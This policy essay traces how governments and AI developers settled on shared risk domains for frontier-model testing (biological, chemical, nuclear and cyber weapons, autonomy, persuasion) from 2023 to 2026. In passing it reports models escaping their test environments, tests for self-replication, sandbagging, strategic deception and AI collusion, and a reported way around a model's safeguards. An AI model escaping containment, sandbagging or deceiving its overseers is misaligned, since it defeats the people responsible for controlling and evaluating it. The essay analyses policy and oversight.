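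Officials had no agreed way to measure these abilities, so until they found one, the reporting rules applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), a commentary by staff of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, officials said they chose this number to catch future models but not existing ones. Leaks suggested that GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. The computing power used for large models was doubling about every ten months. At that rate, a model could have crossed the threshold by mid-2024, about 23 months after GPT-4 finished training.

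Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, had a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³ operations. Biology was the only subject with its own threshold. In the CNAS commentary, Tim Fist approved of this and gave the example of the drug-discovery program that had generated toxic molecules. That example shows a weakness in the rule. The program was a small chemistry model that had not been trained on biological sequences, so the threshold would almost certainly not have covered it.

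Biology also got special attention in other parts of the order. Biden told officials to study how AI could increase biological risks and to set up a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA. Bill Drexel, also of CNAS, linked this emphasis to Dario Amodei's warning to the Senate in July. RAND staff had also contributed to drafting the order.

Paul Scharre, the think tank's director of studies, called all three risks in the definition "somewhat speculative", though he thought existing models showed early signs of them. He also pointed out that Biden had not explained what would happen if the government found a company's safety measures inadequate. Companies had to report but did not need permission to release a model.

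### The memorandum of October 2024

A year later, Biden divided the testing among government agencies in a national security memorandum. These are the main assignments in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), a copy kept in a database of AI policies:

| Subject | Unclassified testing | Classified testing |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | AI Safety Institute at NIST | National Security Agency (NSA) |
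| Biological and chemical weapons | AI Safety Institute | Energy Department pilot, with advice from Homeland Security |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | National Nuclear Security Administration | National Nuclear Security Administration |
| Autonomy | AI Safety Institute | None assigned |
| Privacy, discrimination, free expression | AI Safety Institute, "as appropriate" | None assigned |

The arrangement follows the agencies' existing responsibilities. The NSA spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, so it already employed hackers. The nuclear agency already held secret information that private companies lacked. No security agency had a similar responsibility for autonomy, which was assigned only to the new institute.

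Classified tests on biological weapons were the least developed. Agencies had 210 days to draw up a plan for them, which had to include ways to ensure that nobody mistook the tests for an attempt to build weapons. An international treaty bans developing biological weapons, and a government that measures how well a model helps to make one could appear to be breaking it.

Companies took part in all of this voluntarily. The memorandum gave the institute 180 days to test at least two models before their release, and the NSA 120 days to develop its hacking tests. Biden left office 88 days after issuing it, so all of these testing deadlines fell during his successor's term.

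### A new name for the testing centre

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. That ended reporting based on the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, but officials kept the government's testing centre, the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In its announcement, the department told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

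Those are three of the four subjects that Biden's memorandum had named for the institute's unclassified tests. The fourth was autonomy, which the department may have left out because it didn't consider the risk demonstrable. The department also dropped privacy and discrimination. It asked the centre to look for "malign foreign influence" from rival countries' AI systems, which is about as close as federal testing policy came to persuasion, but this concerned whose interests a foreign model might serve rather than how well a model can change people's minds.

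### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Trump issued his order of 2 June in response to Mythos and similar models, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026).

The plans became less strict as officials worked on them. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the spring, and that an early draft would have made the review compulsory. In May Trump abandoned a draft that gave the government 90 days with each model. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, called the cut to 30 days "a game changer" because companies could complete the review alongside their other release preparations.

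The final text of *Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to create a classified way of measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order prohibits using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

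Biden's order covered models trained on biological data at a thousandth of the computing power it required for other models, but under Trump's order, biological skill alone doesn't qualify a model for review. This may matter less for general-purpose models, because those that are best at hacking also tend to be good at science, and officials with access to one could ask it about viruses as well. But a specialised biological model that can't hack would escape review. Thirty days is also too short for the strongest kind of biology test, since the 2025 laboratory trial with novices took eight weeks.

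The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents the order as part of a move from AI safety towards AI security. It warns that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. It also mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, so officials had not relied on voluntary cooperation alone.

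*New AI Executive Order Calls For Frontier Model Security* (Mondaq, 2026), by lawyers at the firm Skadden, describes the scheme as a continuation of the 2023 commitments, now centred on cybersecurity and national security. The method is similar, since both are voluntary and concern new models before release. But in 2023 companies promised to run the tests themselves and publish reports, while in 2026 the government got access to the models and kept its measurements secret.

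### What the August deadline produced

The agencies finished on time, but the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework for cooperating with companies is unclassified, but the White House would not publish it, Constantin (2026) reported on 3 August in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and on 4 August officials met those three companies, Meta, Nvidia and others. Smaller developers resented the secrecy, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

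Later that month Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said the agency wanted "access to all the models" but would not name the companies involved (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026) reports that he also did not indicate whether any developer had yet used the scheme, and that the White House had excluded open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. This is a serious gap in a scheme about hacking, because users can strip the safeguards from such models and the developer can't withdraw them. Officials can still test an open-weight model after its release, as NIST did with a Chinese one in July, but by then attackers have it too.

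The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. The executive order makes hacking the trigger, but without the framework, outsiders don't know how skilled a model has to be or whether officials test for anything else once they have access.

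### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump has told federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". The companies promised four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

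According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the monitoring should cover "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". The Commerce Department had given its testing centre the same three subjects, in the same order, the year before. The list omits nuclear and radiological weapons, perhaps because companies can't test for them properly without government help, though the word "like" leaves room for other subjects.

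The companies also promised to monitor their models' alignment and to make sure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* links this clause to incidents disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in which models escaped their test environments. Biden's order had described a model evading human control as a future possibility. By 2026 officials and companies were responding to actual incidents, so the wording is narrower. It covers break-ins by models but does not mention self-replication or AI research automation.

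Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. It could still have some legal effect. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that did not sign. If so, the accord's choice of subjects matters more than its lack of legal force suggests. The list of subjects may also change again. The Super Intelligence Force, a new group of senior officials, has 120 days from early October to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

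### The California and New York laws

State lawmakers kept more of the 2023 definition than the federal government did. California's Senate Bill 53 counts expert-level CBRN help, unsupervised cyberattacks or crimes, and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user as routes to catastrophe. These correspond closely to the three examples in Biden's revoked order. The law also excludes information that people could find in a similar form elsewhere, so it is partly a test of uplift.

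The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 had a list similar to California's, but its threshold was 100 deaths or serious injuries, about twice as high. The state later amended the act to bring it closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027. Neither state's law lists persuasion as a way to cause a catastrophe, although California's list of crimes includes theft by deception.

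## How did the list spread to other governments and international reports?

The British government had almost no experts of its own when it began testing frontier models. When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of its AI taskforce in June 2023, the department that housed the taskforce employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join. Hogarth quickly brought in more expertise, often from people and organisations that had already tested models for American companies.

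### The British taskforce

The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) warned in its first progress report, that September, that AI that gets better at writing software could increase cybersecurity threats, for example, and AI that gets better at modelling biology could increase biosecurity threats. Three of the seven initial members of its advisory board were senior national security officials, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Two others were the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, and Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center had tested GPT-4 for self-replication.

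By the end of October, the Frontier AI Taskforce had eleven partner organisations. They included Christiano's evaluation team for autonomy, the security company Trail of Bits for hacking, and Gryphon Scientific and RAND, which had both worked on biological weapons. Heidy Khlaaf, who had previously run the safety evaluation of OpenAI's code-writing model, Codex, led the Trail of Bits work. Britain therefore took on its domains partly by hiring specialists who already knew how to test for them.

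The taskforce also recruited Rumman Chowdhury, who had led the public red-teaming event at DEF CON, to work on social harms. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, helped design social evaluations.

The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper from October 2023, was broader than the taskforce's two examples. It grouped risks under three headings:

- Societal harms: a worse information environment, disrupted labour markets, and bias.
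- Misuse: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and disinformation.
- Loss of control: people handing important decisions to AI, or AI systems gaining influence for themselves.

The paper reported that nobody knew whether frontier AI helped with dangerous science more than web search did, because studies had not yet controlled for this. It called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". It also suggested that discrimination by a model could be seen as an alignment problem, since the model behaves in ways its developers did not intend, whereas company frameworks usually treat discrimination and alignment separately.

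### Bletchley and Seoul

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration discusses fairness, bias and privacy, which it calls "critically important", before it turns to frontier AI. On frontier AI, the governments express special concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the amplification of disinformation. They attribute the danger to misuse or to problems of control. They don't mention chemical or nuclear weapons.

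China signed the declaration. On the summit's second day, eleven governments and the leading companies agreed to work together on testing, but China was not among them.

Ideas also passed from companies to governments. The British government told Parliament that it had encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies before the summit. In its October 2023 update for the summit, OpenAI described a plan for companies in the Frontier Model Forum to warn each other confidentially about dangerous capabilities. The companies would start with CBRN, which OpenAI called a "national security-related" domain, along with self-replication, deception and manipulation.

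The next summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, produced two texts that handled domains differently. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, but the text does not name any domains. Each company had to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them and give examples. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

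The commitments let each company choose which risks to cover, but most chose similar ones. Ten of the sixteen companies are among the twelve that METR later compared, and nearly all of those twelve cover biology and hacking. Companies that had yet to write a framework could consult those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which were all public by the summit.

The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), from ministers of 27 countries and the European Union, was more specific. It describes severe risks that could come from AI that can meaningfully help non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, or that can evade human oversight, for example through deception or "autonomous replication and adaptation". Christiano's evaluation team had used that phrase for its own tests the year before.

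The ministers did not include hacking among their examples, although they had named it at Bletchley, and they did not explain why. Naver, a South Korean company, covers the same two subjects in its framework and also leaves out hacking, though this may be a coincidence. China attended the meeting, but *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the British government's press release, does not list it among the signatories.

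The ministers hoped to have proposals for shared thresholds ready by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but that summit ended without agreed thresholds.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at Bletchley also wanted a shared account of the science. The UK government commissioned Bengio to chair a report, with advice from a panel of representatives from the participating countries. Staff from the British institute that grew out of the taskforce coordinated the work. The interim edition appeared in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026 under the name International AI Safety Report.

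All three editions divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The January 2025 edition covers the following subjects:

| Group | Risks with their own section, January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyberattacks; biological and chemical attacks |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable products; bias; loss of control |
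| Systemic risks | Labour markets; unequal access to AI research; market concentration; the environment; privacy; copyright |

This list is much wider than any developer's list of domains, but all five standard domains fit somewhere in it, with autonomy under loss of control. The interim edition had almost the same sections. For 2026, Bengio's team chose to focus on newer risks from the most capable systems. It kept the section on labour markets, added one on people's ability to make their own decisions, and dropped the separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. This brought the report somewhat closer to the developers' lists.

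The report's broader coverage had little effect on the tests that companies run before release. The report reviews other people's research, so it can discuss risks that no laboratory test could measure, such as mass unemployment. It also had no power to tell developers what to test. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) names three credible dangers that developers' usual tests don't cover: a gradual loss of control, environmental harm and geopolitical conflict.

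### How the British institute narrowed its tests

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023. In its plan for evaluations, the AI Safety Institute (2024) set out four areas of work:

- Misuse, with separate workstreams for chemical and biological capabilities and for hacking.
- Societal impacts, including how conversations with AI affect people.
- Autonomous systems, including whether models can copy themselves, deceive or persuade people, or build more capable models.
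- Safeguards, meaning how well a model's protections resist attack.

The broad concern about losing control in the discussion paper had become a set of abilities that researchers could test. Disinformation, one of the paper's three kinds of misuse, did not get its own workstream, and persuasion moved to the workstream on autonomous systems. AISI said its first plan included only risks that were significant and plausible, and that AISI or a partner had the skills to test. The choice of partners in 2023 therefore affected what Britain tested. AISI said it would add other risks as it built up its staff.

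The same document reports an early test on bias. AISI invented profiles of teenagers and asked a language model for career advice, changing only details such as the parents' jobs. For a teenager interested in French and history, the model recommended diplomacy 93% of the time when the parents were affluent and 13% of the time when they were not, usually suggesting historian instead. The test shows that AISI could measure some societal risks with controlled experiments.

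But AISI did not make bias part of its regular tests of new models. According to *Our fourth progress report* (2024), the tests it ran on publicly available models that April covered hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems, with no published category for societal impacts.

On 14 February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also gained a team working with the Home Office on criminal misuse. The change affected the institute's remit more than its testing of new models, which had already left out bias.

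Under its new name, the AI Security Institute still reports on self-replication and sandbagging, which have no obvious link to crime or hostile states. It also still reports on persuasion and on people's use of AI to research political issues.

### Tests with other countries

Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to make their institutes' tests compatible, and Britain announced a partnership with Canada the next month. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Both tests covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development skills. The Claude test also covered safeguards.

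A larger network of institutes, with members including Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union, chose less sensitive subjects for its first joint exercise that November. It tested models' general knowledge, their tendency to invent facts and their performance in different languages. Later exercises tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. Secrecy probably explains part of the difference, because governments can share language tests more easily than questions about pathogens. The network's choices are also evidence that institutes outside Britain and America did not simply adopt the British list when they could choose together.

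### The European Union's four risks

The EU had a legal reason to write its own list. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks". Companies that sign the code of practice, published in July 2025, must always assess four of them:

- CBRN: a model makes it much easier to carry out an attack with these weapons, or makes an attack or accident much worse.
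- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: a model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: a model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large groups of people, or of those who make important decisions.

The first draft, in November 2024, also listed large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research as separate risks, but the final version did not. Companies must still look for other systemic risks, including threats to fundamental rights, so discrimination could count as one for a particular model.

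According to Chin's summary, the code's criteria for selecting risks include whether a harm is specific to advanced capabilities, large, fast, likely to cascade, hard to reverse, and asymmetric (a few people could cause it). These criteria resemble those Meta and OpenAI published earlier that year, and they favour sudden disasters over slow ones. Europe still kept manipulation on its list, which is easier to justify under its broader legal definition of harm.

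The table shows how these government texts treat each risk. For Bletchley, it covers only the passage about frontier AI.

| Risk | UK paper, Oct 2023 | Bletchley, Nov 2023 | AISI plan, Feb 2024 | Seoul ministers, May 2024 | EU code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Yes | Yes, as biotechnology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemistry | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | No | No | No | No | Yes |
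| Hacking | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Influence on people | Yes | Yes, as disinformation | Yes | Only as a way to evade oversight | Yes |
| Bias | Yes | No | Yes, under societal impacts | No | No |
| Labour markets | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Biology and loss of control appear in every column. Influence on people is present more often than in company frameworks.

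### China as a test case

If China had arrived at the same list independently, that would suggest the domains follow from the technology rather than from a small group of British and American experts. China's main government document on AI safety is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee for cybersecurity published in September 2024. Chin describes its two main classes of risk. Inherent risks come from models, data and AI systems, while application risks affect cyberspace, the real world, people's thinking, and ethics.

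The framework groups risks differently but describes similar ones. Under real-world risks, the committee warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and could automatically find and exploit software flaws in a wide range of targets. This wording is very close to the definition in President Biden's 2023 executive order, including the reference to non-experts, and the committee most likely drew on it. The framework also lists the possibility of AI escaping human control as an ethical risk.

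A second framework is even closer to the standard list. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published it in July 2025 jointly with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety with Chinese and foreign experts. The laboratory then tested models for seven risks: hacking, biology and chemistry, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. It found that most models had reached its warning level for persuasion, but none had for hacking.

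These documents show that the list spread beyond Britain, America and their allies, but they aren't an independent check on it. Chinese officials were at Bletchley, the Chinese company Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, and researchers in Shanghai could read the same papers as everyone else. China did keep some priorities of its own. Its government framework makes influence on people's thinking a main category, while most American developers gave persuasion a minor place or none.

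### Who carried the list

Several people worked on more than one of these texts. Five of the six people in the table co-wrote *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (May 2023).

| Person | Author of the May 2023 paper | Role in Britain | Role elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Yes | Taskforce adviser; reviewed the discussion paper | Chaired the international report and a working group for the EU code |
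| Paul Christiano | Yes | Taskforce adviser; reviewed the discussion paper | Head of AI safety at the US institute from April 2024 |
| Jade Leung | Yes | Joined the taskforce from OpenAI; later AISI's chief technology officer | – |
| Divya Siddarth | Yes | Joined the taskforce on loan to work on social evaluations | – |
| Markus Anderljung | Yes | – | Vice-chair of a working group for the EU code |
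| Nitarshan Rajkumar | No | The department's first frontier AI researcher | Vice-chair of Bengio's working group for the EU code |

Organisations also spread the list. AISI coordinated the international report while it was testing models, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says AISI's results feed into its regular contact with AI companies, national security partners and other countries. The Seoul commitments gave companies a deadline for writing frameworks. By February 2025, more organisations had joined the original sixteen, according to the government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

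Shared staff are limited evidence of influence, because few people in 2023 knew how to test a frontier model and any government that wanted to do it would have hired from the same group. The people hired also did not always determine what was tested. Siddarth and Chowdhury brought expertise in social harms to the taskforce at about the same time as others brought expertise in weapons, hacking and autonomy, but when AISI published results for new models the following spring, only the last three had become regular subjects of its tests.

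## Why were these domains easier for governments to adopt than others?

Britain had the right experts, but social harms still did not become a regular part of its tests. Two ideas from political science help explain why governments take up some dangers more readily than others.

### Legibility and securitisation

The political scientist James C. Scott used "legibility" to mean how easily officials can identify, record and compare things without local knowledge. His example in Cato Unbound's *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010) is a road between Durham and Guilford, Connecticut, which people in Durham call the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call the Durham Road. Both names work for residents, but an ambulance dispatcher needs a single one, so the state calls it Route 77.

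Officials make things legible by ignoring whatever they don't need to count. Foresters in 18th-century Prussia and Saxony measured a forest by its timber and left out the fodder, medicines and wildlife. They then planted single species in straight rows, which were easier to count. Yields were steady for nearly a century, but the new forests exhausted the soil and were more vulnerable to disease and storms. Scott thought large companies simplify just as much, because for them "simplification must pay".

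*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) applies Scott's idea to how public agencies consult people about AI. An agency can account only for what it has recorded, so it tends to keep comments that fit its categories and filter out others, including those that would limit its power most. Officials choosing which AI dangers to work on probably face a similar pressure, since they can more easily act on a danger that already has an office and a budget.

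Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described securitisation in a 1998 book. In this process, someone with authority presents an issue as a threat to survival, and if the audience agrees, the government can take measures that people would normally reject as undemocratic. The attempt fails if the audience isn't persuaded, according to E-IR's textbook introduction, *Securitisation Theory*. The theory is about how people come to treat something as a security threat, and it doesn't assume that the threat is imaginary.

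The clearest AI example came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the method had revealed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, uses the term "securitisation" for this shift, in which a few people decide who may use a model, with little public debate.

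### Which domains had institutions waiting?

A government is better prepared for a danger if it already has an agency responsible for it, a treaty about it, experts with security clearances, and an accepted way to measure the harm. The table applies these tests to the situation in 2022, mainly in the United States and Britain, and includes discrimination for comparison.

| Danger | Agency | Treaty | Cleared experts | Measure of harm |
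|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Health and defence agencies | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Yes | Infections, deaths |
| Chemistry | Defence agencies, international inspectors | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Yes | Lethal dose, deaths |
| Nuclear weapons | Energy and defence agencies, international inspectors | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Yes | Explosive power, deaths |
| Cyber | NSA, NCSC and others | Budapest Convention, 2001, on crime only | Yes | Cost, severity scores for software flaws |
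| Persuasion | Small units working on foreign influence | None of its own | Some | None agreed |
| Autonomy | None | None | None | None |
| Discrimination | Civil rights agencies | UN convention on racial discrimination, 1965 | Not needed | Gaps in hiring or lending rates |

For weapons and hacking, officials could add AI to work they were already doing. More than 180 countries have joined each of the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons, so most governments already agreed that such weapons were unacceptable. Officials also had a scale for the damage. The Frontier Model Forum notes that Britain's National Risk Register defines a catastrophic event as one that kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. An outbreak or a large cyberattack fits this scale much better than a gradual change in public opinion.

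Proposals for new tests follow the same pattern. In 2026 CSIS recommended that the US testing centre work with the government's cybersecurity agency, the national laboratories and the departments of defence, energy and health. Those bodies are already responsible for hacking, weapons or disease, but none exists mainly to deal with persuasion or models escaping control.

Persuasion shows the effect of institutions most clearly, because the US and the EU treated it differently. In April 2022 the US Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board. Opponents called it a threat to free speech, and the department paused it within weeks and closed it that August. In the terms of Buzan and his colleagues, officials tried to securitise disinformation and the audience rejected the attempt. The US Constitution also protects most false political speech, so an agency would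 have had few powers to use. Also in 2022, the EU passed the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to assess their effects on elections and public debate. The EU's 2025 code for AI developers included harmful manipulation, which no US federal list of risks to test for has included.

The models and most of the companies are the same in both places, so the technology alone can't explain the difference. But Europeans may worry more about manipulation, which would explain both the earlier law and the later code. The whole table has the same problem, because governments create agencies and treaties for things that have already hurt people. They banned poison gas after it killed soldiers in the First World War, and gas would probably be on a list of severe harms even if no inspectors existed.

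Discrimination shows that existing institutions were not enough to get a domain adopted. It had agencies, a treaty and measures, but President Biden's 2023 order left it to civil rights officials, who mostly investigate decisions by employers, landlords and lenders after the fact. They had little reason to test a model before its release. One part of government can therefore understand a danger well while another leaves it out of its tests. Treating a risk as a national security matter helped decide which part took charge, and it let governments use stronger powers over weapons and hacking, such as the defence law behind Biden's reporting rules.

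Nuclear weapons are an exception for a different reason. Governments were better prepared for them than for any other domain in the table, but the secrecy that came with this preparation led OpenAI to stop tracking them. Institutions that help governments adopt a domain can also make it harder for companies to test.

### How autonomy got in without them

The better explanation for why governments adopted autonomy is that officials had few experts of their own and relied on researchers who had long worried about losing control of AI. Legibility can't explain it, because autonomy had no agency, treaty or measure of its own.

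Britain then built some of what was missing. Its new institute took responsibility for autonomy, and RepliBench gave it tasks to score. The scores are useful, but they don't show whether a model that can do the separate tasks could manage a whole escape.

In the United States, autonomy's place among the domains was less secure. No security agency was responsible for it, and the Commerce Department dropped it from the testing centre's priorities in 2025. When the White House accord of September 2026 included a related danger, officials could describe it as hacking, which they already knew how to handle.

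The shift from "safety" to "security" may also have mattered. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) notes that in English "safety" covers harm of any kind, including from faulty machines, while "security" usually implies an enemy. It warns that the renaming of Britain's institute reflected a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus". A focus on security could neglect models that slip out of control, since they have no obvious enemy behind them. So far, the warning has been only partly right, because the British institute still tests for self-replication.

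### The industry's criteria

In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum gave its own reasons for concentrating on a few domains. It recommended safety frameworks especially for risks with four features:

- Marginal risk: the model adds to the danger and isn't just another tool that works about as well as a search engine.
- Severity and scale: the result could be severe harm to many people, or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars.
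- Credibility: there is a believable path to extreme harm, even if it is unlikely.
- Speed and irreversibility: the harm could be immediate or impossible to undo, so developers might not have time to react.

The Forum added that such risks are "generally acknowledged across jurisdictions" and that international laws and norms already cover some of them, whereas views of other AI risks may vary between cultures. Companies that sell in many countries have good reason to prefer categories that every government recognises.

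The claim is well supported for biological and chemical weapons. It is weaker for autonomy, which had no established laws or norms, and it doesn't justify leaving out persuasion, since the EU and China both treat influence on people as a major AI risk. Governments may also agree on a danger but not on what to do about it. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) found that the United States, the EU and China talk about AI threats in similar ways but respond differently. China, for example, treats them as challenges to social stability and national development.

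### Did the criteria come before the domains?

The Forum's criteria can't have produced the original list, because Anthropic and OpenAI chose their first domains in 2023, at least eighteen months before the criteria appeared. Meta and OpenAI, which like Anthropic are members of the Forum, published very similar criteria in early 2025. The Forum called its report a survey of common practice, so it was mostly explaining choices its members had already made.

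The domains also fit the Forum's four criteria only loosely. Credibility is hard to show for autonomy, which the Forum called "entirely novel" and without established methods of assessment. Many cyberattacks are reversible, although the Forum stressed attacks that disable several critical systems at once. If the Forum had applied all four criteria strictly, biological weapons would have met them most easily, and the other domains would have needed more argument. Google DeepMind, whose parent company belongs to the Forum, added harmful manipulation three months later even though it expected the harm to develop slowly.

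Members also influenced each other directly. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes Anthropic's explanation that it chose which capabilities to cover by drawing on research reports, experts, forecasters, internal discussions and conversations with other companies through the Forum. According to the paper, these sources should also have led Anthropic to consider loss of control as a separate risk. Because companies discussed these choices through the Forum, its meetings had probably helped to create the emerging consensus it reported.

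The criteria could still affect later changes, because companies can use them to reject new domains, and they may have helped OpenAI decide to drop persuasion. But the 2026 order against Anthropic suggests that governments won't necessarily follow them. If Anthropic's account is right, other models could find the same flaws, so Fable posed little marginal risk. Outsiders can't check this because the government hasn't published its evidence.

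### The critics' case

Heidy Khlaaf led a security company's work for Britain's taskforce before joining the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI developers have replaced established safety engineering with weaker methods and justified the change on national security grounds.

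Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis, thought that experts should estimate a risk but that society, through its democratic institutions, should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. Engineers then have to show that a particular system meets the limit set for it. Under one widely used standard, equipment at the strictest level may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

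AI developers, by contrast, both estimate the danger and decide what is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West object to what they see as the justifications for this, a supposed arms race with China and speculative catastrophes. They also object to testing a model's general abilities instead of its reliability in a particular job. They point out that aviation regulators certify a specific aircraft design against specific requirements and have no standard test for vehicles in general.

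Khlaaf and Myers West are mainly concerned about military AI. They cite press reports that Israel's military used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations in Gaza to help choose targets, although such models are less accurate in Arabic. None of the five standard domains covers this harm. In 2024 they and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, had argued that concentrating on CBRN weapons drew attention away from military surveillance and targeting. Security agencies look for threats from enemies and are less likely to list harms from their own use of AI, which is a serious weakness of the national-security framing.

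In a related point about hacking, RUSI worries that attention to the most advanced models will distract organisations from basic protections, such as secure logins and checks on the software they buy.

The critics have a strong case that companies should not decide alone which risks are acceptable. Even the Frontier Model Forum wrote that companies can publish their thresholds, but that this decision requires public debate. California's law sets numerical thresholds for what counts as a catastrophe, but it does not set a tolerable probability of one.

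The demand for numerical limits is harder to meet. Engineers can use past failures to estimate how often a valve will fail, but there is no similar record of novices trying to build weapons with AI, so any figure would be mostly a guess. The misuse of AI in war does not show that testing for biological risk is a mistake, since governments could require both kinds of test.

### What shared categories made possible

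The main defence of the standard list is that it helped rivals work together. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Anthropic and Google both judged CBRN risk by how far a model helps non-experts to obtain and use weapons, much as US government guidance and the EU's AI Act do. Organisations that assess the same risk in the same way can compare their results. The Forum helped fund the laboratory trial that gave novices models from three competing companies, and in late 2024 the British and American institutes tested the same models for the same abilities. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic had the US government, the British institute and private groups spend thousands of hours in total trying to get past the model's safeguards, with hacking as one of the main concerns.

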